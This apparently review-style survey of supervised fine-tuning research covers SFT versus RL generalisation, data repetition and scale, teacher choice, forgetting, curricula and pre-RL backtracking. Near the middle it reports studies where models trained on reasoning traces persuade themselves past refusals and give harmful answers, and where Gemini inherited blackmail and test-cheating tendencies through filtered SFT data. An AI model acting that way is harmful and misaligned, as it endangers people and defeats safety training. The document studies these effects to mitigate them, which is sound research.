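Roboticists would argue that a learner has to see its own mistakes to learn how to recover from them. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this explanation applies to a language model without some way to backtrack, because the model cannot delete what it has written. Summaries of short posts are a poor place to look for recovery from mistakes. But a model can retract a step in words, and reasoning models often do. The roboticists' explanation may matter much more for correcting a slip or abandoning a harmful answer than for summaries, though none of these comparisons tested that.

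## How much data, of what quality and from whose outputs

The most informative comparisons of fixed and fresh pairs kept the loss the same and changed only the data. The wider debate about SFT has instead often compared SFT as a whole with RL as a whole and drawn a general lesson about the two methods. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) states the best-known version in its title. Later researchers have tested that lesson by changing how long SFT runs, how many examples it uses and who wrote them.

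### Two games with a changed rule

Chu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads text and images, on two tasks. In GeneralPoints, the model has to combine the values of four playing cards into an expression equal to 24. In V-IRL, it follows written directions through city streets. Each task's prompt states a rule, which the researchers changed for the test. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The navigation commands were compass directions during training but turns such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test.

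SFT and RL started from the same model, which had already received some SFT, and used equal amounts of computation. The table gives scores under the changed rule, as the share of card hands solved or of navigation steps taken correctly.

| Task | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
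| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

SFT also did worse when only the appearance of the cards changed. After training on black suits, the SFT model solved 13.7 per cent of hands with red suits, down from 23.6 per cent, while the RL model solved 41.2 per cent.

The 1.3 per cent score for navigation is suspiciously low. A model that could no longer navigate would probably get more steps right by guessing among a few possible turns. It seems more likely that the model kept answering with compass directions, which no longer counted as correct.

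RL also needed favourable conditions. During training, a program checked the model's answer and returned the result, and the model could then try again. With up to ten checks, RL improved performance on the text card game under the changed rule by 5.99 points, but with one check the gain was only 0.48. RL failed altogether when Chu and colleagues skipped the initial SFT, because the base model's responses rambled and the program could not find an answer to reward. RL also failed to restore performance under the changed rule when it started from a model that had received too much SFT.

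Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested whether SFT models ignore a changed instruction. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their Sokoban data paired 3,981 positions with the correct move, always given as "up", "down", "left" or "right". When the prompt introduced new commands, such as numbers or letters, the SFT models solved none of the puzzles. When the researchers scored answers to the same prompts by the old commands, Qwen2.5-7B solved 93 per cent, so it could still play but was ignoring the new instructions.

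This happened because the line that defines the commands was identical in every training example, so reading it did not lower the SFT loss. Lin and colleagues therefore replaced the four commands in each example with random words and stated their meanings in the prompt. They also tried demonstrations with a written chain-of-thought. The table shows the share of puzzles that Qwen2.5-7B solved.

| Training | Original commands | Commands renamed to random symbols | Larger grid with two boxes |
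|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on moves only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT on moves, varied commands | 91% | 84% | 9% |
| SFT with chain-of-thought | 100% | 22% | 28% |
| SFT with both | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 55% | 10% |

Varying the commands in the training data solved the problem of renamed commands but didn't solve harder puzzles, where chain-of-thought helped. With both varied commands and chain-of-thought, SFT did better than RL on every Sokoban test.

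The comparison favours SFT in two ways. The chain-of-thought demonstrations came from a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had first trained on each task with RL, and they kept only its correct answers, so RL had already found the solutions that SFT imitated. The RL baseline was also weak, since the Llama model reached only 43 per cent on the original version of Sokoban. In the card game with five cards instead of four, RL did better than SFT with Llama, solving 37 per cent against SFT's 23. Even so, the experiment disproves the strong reading of Chu's title, because ordinary SFT can learn to follow a changed rule if the rule varies in the training data, though someone has to foresee what will vary. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) likewise attributes the gap in models that read images to the data, and tries to narrow it by filtering the examples.

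### A dip before the recovery

Short training runs can also make SFT look worse than it is. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems, each with a long chain-of-thought written by Qwen3-32B and a final answer checked by a program. After one pass through the data, the 14B model was much better at mathematics, but it had improved little at coding and science and had got worse at following instructions. Earlier critics of SFT had reported the same pattern.

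Ren and colleagues then extended training to eight passes. Several scores outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and ended above those of the original model. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, went from 44.1 per cent before training to 63.3 per cent at the end. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, it went from 37.5 to 55.1 per cent.

Answer length rose sharply early in training, when scores were lowest, and then declined. In the early answers, the model often kept exploring paths that led nowhere. As scores recovered, correct answers contained more self-checking, and later they became shorter. The model seems to have learned to keep thinking before it learned when to stop, so it may have only partly learned a generation-time behaviour when it is evaluated after one pass.

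Longer training is not always better. When Ren and colleagues doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and ran 16 passes, scores eventually fell even in mathematics, and the answers grew longer again.

RL on the same base model, with the same problems and the same number of updates, did worse than SFT on all five reasoning benchmarks. This shows that either method can come out ahead, but not that SFT is the better method, because the SFT data contained solutions by a larger model, which RL did not have, and the two runs used different amounts of computation.

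### Repeating examples or adding new ones

More examples from the same source make the model a more accurate copy of that source. Under the bound from Foster and colleagues, quadrupling the number of examples halves the largest possible distance between the model and the source. But the new examples contain the same kinds of prefix as the old ones. Suppose a careful demonstrator makes a certain slip in 1 of 100,000 solutions, while the student makes it in 1 of 20. On average, 10,000 demonstrations contain the slip 0.1 times, while 10,000 of the student's own outputs contain it 500 times. Collecting 500 demonstrations of what to do after the slip would take 50 million of the demonstrator's solutions.

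Repeating the same examples can work better than adding new ones. Ren and colleagues compared three schedules with 640 updates each.

| Examples | Passes | Examples per update | Total processed | AIME24 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 20,000 | 48.0% | 46.8% |
| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 20,000 | 61.7% | 59.9% |
| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 160,000 | 66.0% | 63.3% |

The first two rows are the fair comparison because the model processed the same amount of text in both. Eight passes through an eighth of the data worked clearly better than one pass through all of it. In the last row, more varied data still helped at the same number of passes, although that run processed eight times as much text.

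Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found an even larger effect of repetition. They trained Olmo3-7B on long reasoning traces for 51,200 updates, using one example per update. A single pass through 51,200 examples gave an average accuracy of 17 per cent on two years of AIME problems and GPQA, while thirty-two passes through 1,600 examples gave 39 per cent. They chose the learning rate for the single-pass run, so the comparison did not favour repetition.

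Much of this gain came from learning to finish answers within the limit of 30,000 tokens. The single-pass models finished only 24 per cent of their answers, while the models with 32 passes finished about 89 per cent. Unfinished answers cannot score, so the single-pass models' 17 per cent correct means that roughly 70 per cent of their finished answers were right, compared with roughly 44 per cent after 32 passes. The single-pass models probably finished on easier problems, so their reasoning was not necessarily better. Repetition clearly improved the ability to stop, but the overall scores combine this with the ability to solve a problem.

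The model did not reliably learn to stop from more than 50,000 demonstrations when it saw each only once, even though every one had a proper ending. Repeating demonstrations helped without adding new endings, so a lack of examples does not easily explain the failure. Kopiczko and colleagues found that the benefit of repetition levelled off once the model could predict nearly every token of its training data. By then its loss on unseen demonstrations had risen substantially, which developers would normally take as a sign to stop training earlier. The researchers call the mechanism behind the benefit an open problem.

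### Small sets and large sets

The idea that a small dataset can be enough for fine-tuning predates reasoning models. In 2023, LIMA fine-tuned a large model on about 1,000 carefully chosen conversations. Chu and colleagues cite it as evidence that SFT is a "format teacher", which shows a pretrained model how to present what it learned in pretraining. In 2025, the s1 and LIMO projects applied the idea to reasoning, again with around 1,000 examples. Kopiczko and colleagues note that s1 made 5 passes over its data and LIMO made 15.

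Large datasets can achieve much more than small ones. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1.2 million reasoning traces, which raised its accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 8.0 to 53.3 per cent without any RL. Their data also outperformed LIMO and s1.1, the successor to s1, when they trained the same model on each dataset.

Quantity does not account for all of that improvement. The project's successive models show how much the choice of data contributed.

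| Model | Training examples | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 12.7% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 25.3% |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 38.7% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 53.3% |

The last step added only a fifth more examples but brought the largest gain. Between these two versions, Guha and colleagues had run more than 1,000 experiments on how to choose questions and teachers. Several of the results contradict common assumptions about quality. Filtering out wrong answers made no significant difference. Sampling up to 16 answers to each question was an effective way to enlarge the dataset. Questions from one or two good sources worked better than a mixture of 8 or 16. Models trained on QwQ-32B's answers did better than those trained on DeepSeek-R1's, although DeepSeek-R1 had the best test scores of the teachers.

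The same is true of agents, which use tools over many steps. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 100,000 agent traces. Its average score on seven benchmarks rose from 22.8 to 44.8 per cent, while a competing model trained on 264,000 traces scored 40.9 per cent. In smaller experiments with 10,000 traces each, they compared 95 ways of producing tasks, and an 8-billion-parameter model's score on a sample of software problems ranged from 0 to 32 per cent depending on the method. In the largest runs, reusing the few best sources brought diminishing returns, so they added new ones. The best variety of sources may therefore depend on how much data a developer wants.

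A plausible way to reconcile these results is that small datasets bring out abilities the model gained in pretraining, while larger ones add skill. Some of the best evidence comes from Kopiczko and colleagues, who trained Olmo3-7B on mathematics solutions from two teachers, one with 0.6 billion parameters and the other with 8 billion. They measured the share of problems that the student solved in at least one of several attempts. With 6,400 updates, the best result was almost the same for both teachers, at 54.0 and 55.0 per cent. With 25,600 updates and larger datasets, it fell to 49.5 per cent for the small teacher and rose to 66.6 per cent for the large one. On this reading, even a weak teacher's solutions can prompt a student to use reasoning abilities it already has, but the student needs a stronger teacher to learn much new mathematics.

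Training on traces from the 8-billion-parameter teacher that ended in a wrong answer worked about as well as training on correct ones. Training on wrong traces gave 40.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME and 33.3 per cent on the 2025 one, compared with 37.3 and 34.2 per cent for correct traces. The wrong traces may have come from harder problems, which could have made up for their errors.

The distinction between bringing out a skill and adding one also fits the earlier results on generation-time behaviours. Small datasets were enough for Tsui and for Qi and colleagues, whose models already had the underlying ability, while Ye's models lacked it and needed far more training. The distinction is not sharp, however. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, either description could apply.

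### What ordinary fine-tuning data can erase

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can make a model less accurate when the examples are ordinary answers instead of reasoning traces. Daras, Papachristou and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient LLMs*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on about 20,000 general instructions and answers. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, rose from 45.5 to 76.3 per cent, but its accuracy fell from 43.5 to 36.4 per cent on MATH and from 60.4 to 51.4 per cent on TriviaQA.

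With 215,000 examples, more training passes made the trade-off worse. Going from two passes to six raised the IFEval score from 71.0 to 80.8 per cent but lowered the MATH score from 37.3 to 30.0. Stopping early would preserve more mathematical ability, but the model would follow instructions less well.

Daras and colleagues reduce this damage by using a frozen copy of the original model as a second teacher. On a quarter of the updates, training pulls the new model's predictions towards those of the frozen copy. They compare the predictions only after softening both with a temperature $T$. The objective for each token is

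$$-\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi_{\text{ref}}^{(T)}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta^{(T)}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

where $\pi^{(T)}$ is proportional to $\pi^{1/T}$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. At their usual setting of $T = 2.5$, probabilities of 99 and 1 per cent for two tokens become about 86 and 14. If fine-tuning cut the rarer token to 0.01 per cent, its softened probability would fall from 14 to 2.5, a large and costly change. The penalty therefore discourages the model from giving up unlikely options altogether. As $T$ grows, all softened distributions become alike and the method turns into ordinary SFT.

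With the 20,000 examples, the method raised the 4-billion-parameter model's MATH score to 42.2 per cent, nearly its original level, but IFEval fell to 71.0. Setting the temperature separately for each source of data brought IFEval back up to 77.1. Across dataset sizes, the average improvement over ordinary SFT was 15.4 per cent with 1 per cent of the data, 3.4 per cent with 10 per cent and 8.6 per cent with all of it. The larger improvement with the full dataset than with 10 per cent suggests that overfitting to small sets was not the only problem. For reasoning traces, the improvement was 3.5 per cent.

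These results do not necessarily contradict Kopiczko's finding that repetition caused less forgetting than new data, because Kopiczko and colleagues measured forgetting with MMLU, by comparing the probabilities that the model gave to the answer options. A multiple-choice test can miss damage to abilities that require a long written answer. When Daras and colleagues increased the number of passes from two to six, MMLU fell by only 1.3 points, while MATH fell by 7.3. Kopiczko's data also taught long reasoning, so repeating them strengthened the ability that Daras's data weakened.

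### What reasoning traces pass on

To separate the content of the training data from its form, Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on four datasets of about 20,000 examples each. Three used the same mathematics problems. One had the full reasoning traces, another had only the step-by-step summaries that followed them, and the third had solutions written by people, many of them short or missing steps. The fourth dataset contained traces for Countdown, the number puzzle from the experiments on backtracking.

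| Training data | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, full traces | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Mathematics, summaries only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Mathematics, human solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown, full traces | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Countdown requires only basic arithmetic, yet training on its traces improved performance on competition mathematics far more than training on tidy solutions to real mathematics problems did. The traces are full of attempts, checks and changes of direction, so the most natural explanation is that the model learned these procedures and applied them elsewhere. It may also simply have learned to write more before answering, which gives it more room to calculate. Either way, the model learned something about how to proceed during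 generation from another model's finished texts.

Training on the human solutions hurt performance on every measure. An experimenter who used only those solutions would have concluded that SFT does not generalise. The solutions were also shorter and less complete than the summaries, so human authorship may not be the reason.

The benefit depended on the model. The Countdown traces raised the AIME score of Qwen3-8B from 12.0 to 26.0 per cent, but raised that of InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model with weaker reasoning, only from 1.7 to 2.3. Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models of four sizes on the mathematics traces. The smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse on every benchmark. It kept writing long answers to the end of training, so it had apparently copied the length of the traces without learning to use it.

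Training on reasoning traces also made the models less safe. Ren and colleagues tested three base models on 300 harmful instructions before and after training. The full mathematics traces substantially increased the number of harmful answers in all three, while the summaries increased it much less. Before training, the models often refused briefly. Afterwards, they tended to begin with a warning, justify answering with phrases such as "for educational purposes" and then provide the harmful details.

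A program that searched for such phrases found this kind of self-persuasion in 6.3 per cent of Qwen3-14B's responses before training, 31.0 per cent after training on summaries and 67.3 per cent after training on full traces. The program counted only responses with more than two such phrases, so longer reasoning was more likely to qualify simply because of its length. But within the run on full traces, the share of responses with self-persuasion closely tracked the share of harmful answers.

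Ren and colleagues suggest that the models learned from the traces to keep trying until they got round an obstacle, and came to treat refusal as another obstacle. On this account, the same behaviour that lets a model abandon a failed calculation also lets it abandon a refusal. The recovery examples of Qi and colleagues instead trained models to switch from complying to refusing. Mathematics traces don't show a model which kinds of decision it should reconsider, so developers who teach backtracking may have to include safety examples as well.

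### Answers from another model

Almost all the reasoning data above came from a model other than the one in training. Training on another model's ordinary chat answers can do surprising harm. In the study where models trained on their own pirate answers with little damage, the researchers also trained them on other models' answers to everyday requests. They tested each model on 200 questions from each of four tests. Scores on MMLU and IFEval mostly held up, but some models became much worse at MATH-500 and olympiad problems, especially the hardest problems. Removing the few simple mathematics questions from the training data made no difference.

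Imitation of weaker teachers can explain only part of the damage. Weaker teachers tended to cause more of it, but Qwen models also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both of which were stronger than the students. A regression on the gap in ability between teacher and student predicted substantial damage even when there was no gap.

The results fit poorly with a second possible explanation, that unfamiliar text forces large, erratic changes to the weights. The damage an answer did correlated only weakly with how unpredictable it was to the student. Lists of three-digit numbers from another model were even less predictable than that model's chat answers but did much less damage.

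The third explanation was that training had simply added noise to the weights. To test this, the researchers marked each training example with one of two modes, so that a student would learn the other model's manner in only one of them. Mathematical ability then fell in that mode but not in the other, which random damage to the weights would not produce. However, when they updated all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model instead of using LoRA, its ability fell in both modes.

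The researchers tentatively favour a fourth explanation, that the student adopts a style in which it reasons badly. For example, after training on a small Llama model's answers, Qwen models stopped laying out their mathematics in their usual format. This would also explain why MMLU scores dropped little, since a multiple-choice answer is a single token, too short to involve a style of reasoning.

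The paper's best evidence is that the damage can be reversed. Students that had learned from the small Llama model usually regained most of their lost performance after brief training on chat answers they had written before learning from it, although those answers had nothing to do with the tests. The ability returned so quickly that it was probably never gone. Starting a student's solution with a few lines from the student's original version also helped. When models that can think before answering learned only from another model's final answers, they lost less ability in their thinking mode, as the explanation predicts.

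Other results fit this explanation less well. Adding samples of the teacher's answers to the training prompts, which was meant to reduce how much of the teacher's style the student absorbed, prevented much of the damage in two models but little in two others. RL on olympiad problems only sometimes restored performance. With 64 attempts at each problem, a damaged Qwen model came closer to the original's performance but still fell slightly short, so it may really have lost some ability.

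Researchers were already worried about imitating other models' style in 2023, when Gudibande and colleagues found that open models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its confident style but remained far behind it in factual accuracy. The newer experiments found a different problem, in which the student model lost the use of abilities it already had.

OpenThoughts shows that training on another model's answers can also greatly improve a student's performance in mathematics. The two findings are compatible if improvement depends on having enough examples in the new style. The OpenThoughts student was trained on over a million long solutions, many of them to mathematics problems, while the chat answers changed how the students wrote without showing them how to solve hard problems in that style. QwQ-32B may also have been a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 partly because it belongs to the same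 family as the student, which would make its style more familiar. Familiarity cannot matter much in every case, though, because Ren and colleagues got similar results when they replaced their Qwen teacher with DeepSeek-R1.

Both Daras's method and the repair with old chat answers keep the model near its own earlier predictions, but they use different prefixes. Daras and colleagues compare predictions on the fine-tuning texts, while the repair uses texts the student generated, which are closer to the prefixes that occur in use.

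### Traits that survive filtering

SFT can pass on safety behaviour as well as reasoning style. *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, a 2026 research update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, compared the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions given only Gemini's SFT after pretraining. The released models had also gone through RL and other stages. The two versions of each model behaved very similarly on a range of safety tests, which measured, among other things, how often a model answered harmful requests, refused harmless ones, made the wrong choice in a dilemma and cheated on a programming task.

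This is hard to reconcile with the idea that SFT teaches only format. The team did not expect the result and claims it only for Gemini. The result also does not show that RL is unnecessary, because the answers in an SFT dataset may come from a model already trained with RL.

Filtering out SFT examples that display an unwanted trait often does not reduce that trait in the trained model. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* investigates why, using three traits that Gemini had after SFT alone: doubting that the year was really 2026, sometimes resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived scenario, and expressing distress when a user kept telling it that it was wrong.

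Researchers trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the dataset of Olmo, an open model, and varied only which models had written the answers. With answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the blackmail and the doubts about the date persisted. With the dataset's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, both largely disappeared. Answers from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 led to similar reductions. The distress depended more on the prompts than on which model had answered them.

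The team then looked for the examples responsible. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had an answer that mentioned a date. In one run, they replaced Gemini's answers to only these 734 prompts with Olmo's, and the doubts about the date went away. When they deleted the 734 prompts instead, the doubts remained. The same was true for blackmail with 540 prompts whose answers involved role-play.

Deleting the date prompts removes their terms from the loss, so the model's behaviour on them depends on how it generalises from the remaining data, which is still Gemini's writing. Replacing the responses instead gives the model an explicit target for those prompts. A dataset of error-free solutions also leaves a gap, because it contains no examples of how to continue after a mistake.

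The team does not know how the remaining data transmits the traits. The other answers may contain milder versions that the filter missed, or the model may infer a whole character from them, including traits they don't show. Hidden signals that work only between models with the same initial weights are a less likely explanation, since Flash and Pro have different ones. The traits also transferred at different strengths, with students doubting the date less often than their teachers but blackmailing more often.

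Very little data can be enough to introduce a trait. When the team used Gemini's answers for just 89 safety-related prompts and Olmo's for all the others, the rate of blackmail rose. Olmo's data may make blackmail look rarer than it should, because models trained on them were slightly less likely to notice the opportunity, but these models still blackmailed least when they did notice it. The experiments suggest that developers who want to remove such a trait should replace the relevant answers with a better teacher's rather than delete them, at least for the two traits that depended on the teacher.

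## The order of examples and training stages

After choosing a dataset, a developer still has to decide when the model sees each part of it. Researchers call a deliberate order a *curriculum*, and they use the word for three different things: sorting examples from easy to hard, gradually replacing the demonstrator's prefixes with the model's own, and running several training methods in sequence, such as SFT and then RL. Sorting might help a model learn more from the examples, but it leaves every training prefix unchanged, so it cannot add situations that the dataset lacks.

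### Easy examples first

Hard problems often combine the steps of easier ones, so it seems natural to teach the easy ones first. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, tested this ordering on synthetic puzzles whose difficulty they could set exactly. They trained six models, with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, on easier levels and tested them on harder ones, using the same number of updates for every training schedule. The table shows results for GRPO on arithmetic word problems, with one to five steps in training and eleven or more in testing.

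| Model | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69% | 75% | 76% |

The order of the examples made almost no difference. Mordig and colleagues found the same with SFT, with logic puzzles, and with schedules that ran from hard to easy or mixed the difficulty levels. Response length also hardly varied with the order, but they did not measure whether the models checked or revised their work. They also did not rule out that a curriculum could speed up learning without changing the final result.

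Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about SFT. They sorted 20,000 mathematics examples by several measures of difficulty and trained three base models on them, with the same budget as for shuffled data. In one of the largest effects they found, Llama-3.1-8B solved 70.9 per cent of GSM8K problems when the hardest examples, measured by number of reasoning steps, came first, compared with 62.5 per cent after training on shuffled data and 60.4 per cent when the easiest came first.

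With 512 test problems per benchmark, a three-point difference can easily be due to chance, and this result is one of more than a hundred comparisons. Some of the others look suspicious. On ASDiv, a set of simple word problems, Gemma-3-4B beat the shuffled baseline with all eight difficulty-based orders, which form four pairs of exact opposites. A baseline score that was low by chance would explain this better than any effect of ordering.

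Jia and colleagues also report that training from easy to hard made models less confident in their predictions, while the reverse order kept them decisive. This finding comes closest to a generation-time behaviour, but a model can spread its probability over more tokens without generating a statement such as "I don't know".

A smaller comparison suggests that order may affect the stability of scores more than their peak. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) describes models that learn to design neural networks. At most steps, training in a random order reached about the same peak score as the curriculum, but scores varied more from one pass to the next. The comparison included only one random order.

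The evidence is stronger for DPO. In *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) rated each preference pair by the complexity of its prompt and the clarity of the preference. They counted a prompt as complex if sampled answers to it varied a lot in how predictable they were to another language model, and a pair as clear if a judge gave its two answers very different scores. They divided the pairs into nine groups and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on one group after another. Both benchmarks in the table use a language model as the judge, and the results are averages over five runs.

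| Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 28.4% | 22.1% |
| Standard DPO | 35.2% | 28.6% |
| Nine stages, pairs assigned at random | 34.5% | 27.8% |
| Clearest pairs first | 38.5% | 32.1% |
| Clear pairs with simple prompts first | 41.2% | 35.1% |

The staged runs also updated the reference model whenever the trained model had drifted far from it, so a control with randomly assigned examples was needed to isolate the effect of order. Stages with randomly assigned examples did not help, so the gain of almost seven points on Arena-Hard came from the order. In a blind test, people preferred the final model's answers in 58.3 per cent of comparisons and standard DPO's in 27.0 per cent.

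Training on clear pairs first may reduce the displacement that Razin and colleagues traced to pairs of similar answers, though a judge's scores don't measure similarity inside the model. Li and colleagues measured only how highly judges rated the answers. A pair made up of a repaired solution and an unrepaired one might well be among the hard pairs, and we don't know whether this order helps a model learn from them.

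### Handing over the prefixes

Scheduled sampling, an early remedy for exposure bias from Bengio and colleagues, changes the prefixes the model trains on. At each position, the next token added to the prefix is the demonstration's with probability $\varepsilon$ and the model's own otherwise. During training, $\varepsilon$ falls from near 1 towards 0, but the targets always come from the demonstration.

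The handover to the model's own tokens has to be gradual because an untrained model's tokens are close to random, so it would learn little from reading them. Bengio and colleagues also tried making one random choice per sequence instead of one per token, which worked as badly as using the model's own tokens from the start. In another variant, they drew the replacement tokens uniformly from the vocabulary. This gave about a fifth of the improvement in the captioning score, so a small part of the benefit may have come from noise in general.

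Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed what is wrong with the method by working through outputs of two tokens. Let $P$ be the true distribution and $Q$ the model's. Apart from a term for the first token, the objective is

$$\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P(x_1)} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P(x_2 \mid z)\,\|\,Q(x_2 \mid z)\bigr) + (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q(x_1)} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P(x_2)\,\|\,Q(x_2 \mid z)\bigr)$$

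The first part is ordinary SFT. In the second part, the input is the model's own first token $z$, but the target is the demonstration's second token, which followed the demonstration's first token. The target is therefore independent of $z$, so the best prediction is the overall frequency of each second token, $P(x_2)$.

Suppose half the demonstrations read "yes, please" and half read "no, thanks". When the model has written "yes", the target is "please" half the time and "thanks" the other half. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the model that minimises the objective follows "yes" with "thanks" a quarter of the time. When $\varepsilon$ reaches 0, that rises to half the time, and the second word no longer depends on the first. More data does not correct this, because the error is in the objective.

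At that point the ideal model predicts each token from its position and ignores the words before it. Huszár notes that such a model may be more likely to recover from mistakes. But it recovers only because a mistake has no influence on what it writes next, and for the same reason it could never retract one. He suspects that the method did well in practice because training stopped before it reached this solution.

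Scheduled sampling is flawed because it keeps the old labels, not because it hands over to the learner gradually. DAgger also hands over gradually, but its expert provides new labels for the states the learner reaches.

### What SFT has to supply before RL

RL avoids stale labels by scoring whole rollouts, but it can reinforce only what the model already does some of the time. Cen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior Injection*, derived how much a single GRPO update on one question changes a model's performance. The change is proportional to

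$$\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of sampled answers to that question that are right. It also depends on how strongly learning from one question carries over to others. If every sampled answer is wrong, or every one is right, the update does nothing.

For RL to reinforce a generation-time behaviour, the behaviour must also appear in some of the rollouts and make them succeed more often. If a model backtracks in 1 of 1,000 rollouts and the training program samples a group of eight per question, only about 1 group in 125 contains any backtracking. If it backtracks in 1 of 20, about a third of the groups do. A few demonstrations before RL can raise the rate by that much.

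*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* tested this on Countdown, a number puzzle. After identical RL, Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60 per cent accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B about 30, although both started at a similarly low level. Before RL, Qwen already verified results and backtracked much more often than Llama. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to demonstrate these behaviours. After the same RL, Llama performed as well as Qwen.

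Llama did equally well when all the solutions in the fine-tuning data were wrong, as long as they displayed the habits. It stayed at 30 to 35 per cent when the data contained empty reasoning or placeholder text of the same length, so extra length alone was not enough. When the fine-tuning data mixed the habits, RL made backtracking and verification more common, and setting subgoals and working backwards from the target rarer. Unlike the studies of easy-to-hard order, this one counted generation-time behaviours in the outputs, but it did not measure whether each one came at the right moment.

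More backtracking is not always better. For *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote programs that generate solutions with a chosen number of wrong turns, each followed by a return to the last valid step, and fine-tuned models on these solutions before RL. In Arc 1D, the easiest of the three tasks, the model must find the rule that transforms a row of coloured cells. Each table entry gives the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, in that order.

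| Wrong turns per solution | Arc 1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 / 94 / 92% | 39 / 39 / 38% | 14 / 12 / 10% |
| One | 87 / 92 / 85% | 70 / 59 / 63% | 0 / 21 / 23% |
| Two (five in Sudoku) | 86 / 89 / 87% | 61 / 58 / 48% | 29 / 32 / 25% |
| Three (ten in Sudoku) | 85 / 91 / 83% | 32 / 31 / 44% | 0 / 28 / 27% |

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder tasks need more backtracking. Three tasks are weak evidence for such a rule, and the two zeros for Sudoku suggest that some runs failed. The Countdown result is more convincing, because one wrong turn was best for all three models and later for Qwen3.5-2B. Length may explain part of the gain from no wrong turns to one, since outputs grew from about 110 to 800 tokens. It cannot explain the drop at three wrong turns, where outputs were still about 750 tokens long.

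RL without SFT failed on Sudoku. The reward stayed at 0.1, the amount given for correct formatting alone. But poorly chosen SFT data can be worse than no SFT. In Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B reached 47.9 per cent with RL alone, more than it did after SFT on clean solutions or on solutions with three wrong turns.

Cai and colleagues also found that RL could recover from SFT on the model's own wrong solutions, but not from SFT on solutions shuffled between problems. One model trained on shuffled solutions had learned the phrases of self-correction but not how to correct its work. It wrote that its result was wrong, went back to an earlier step, claimed that the new result matched the problem, and gave an answer unrelated to its working.

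Programs generated both the wrong turns in these datasets and the injected errors that barely helped Wu's models. One likely reason for the better outcome here is that RL followed and could adapt the habit to the errors the models actually made, but this is a guess because Cai and colleagues measured only accuracy. In a small test on MATH, they had a larger model insert one error and its correction into each solution, which raised a 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy after RL from 20.8 to 25.7 per cent.

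Cen and colleagues teach similar habits before RL, with word problems of the kind that Ye and colleagues used. Some of their examples show a solver starting to calculate a quantity too early, noticing that it cannot be solved yet, and going back. Others collect the known information before calculating. Models trained on 2,000 such examples gained more from RL than models trained on datasets enlarged to 8,000 by conventional methods. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the compatible theoretical result that models able to backtrack benefit more from RL with a checkable reward.

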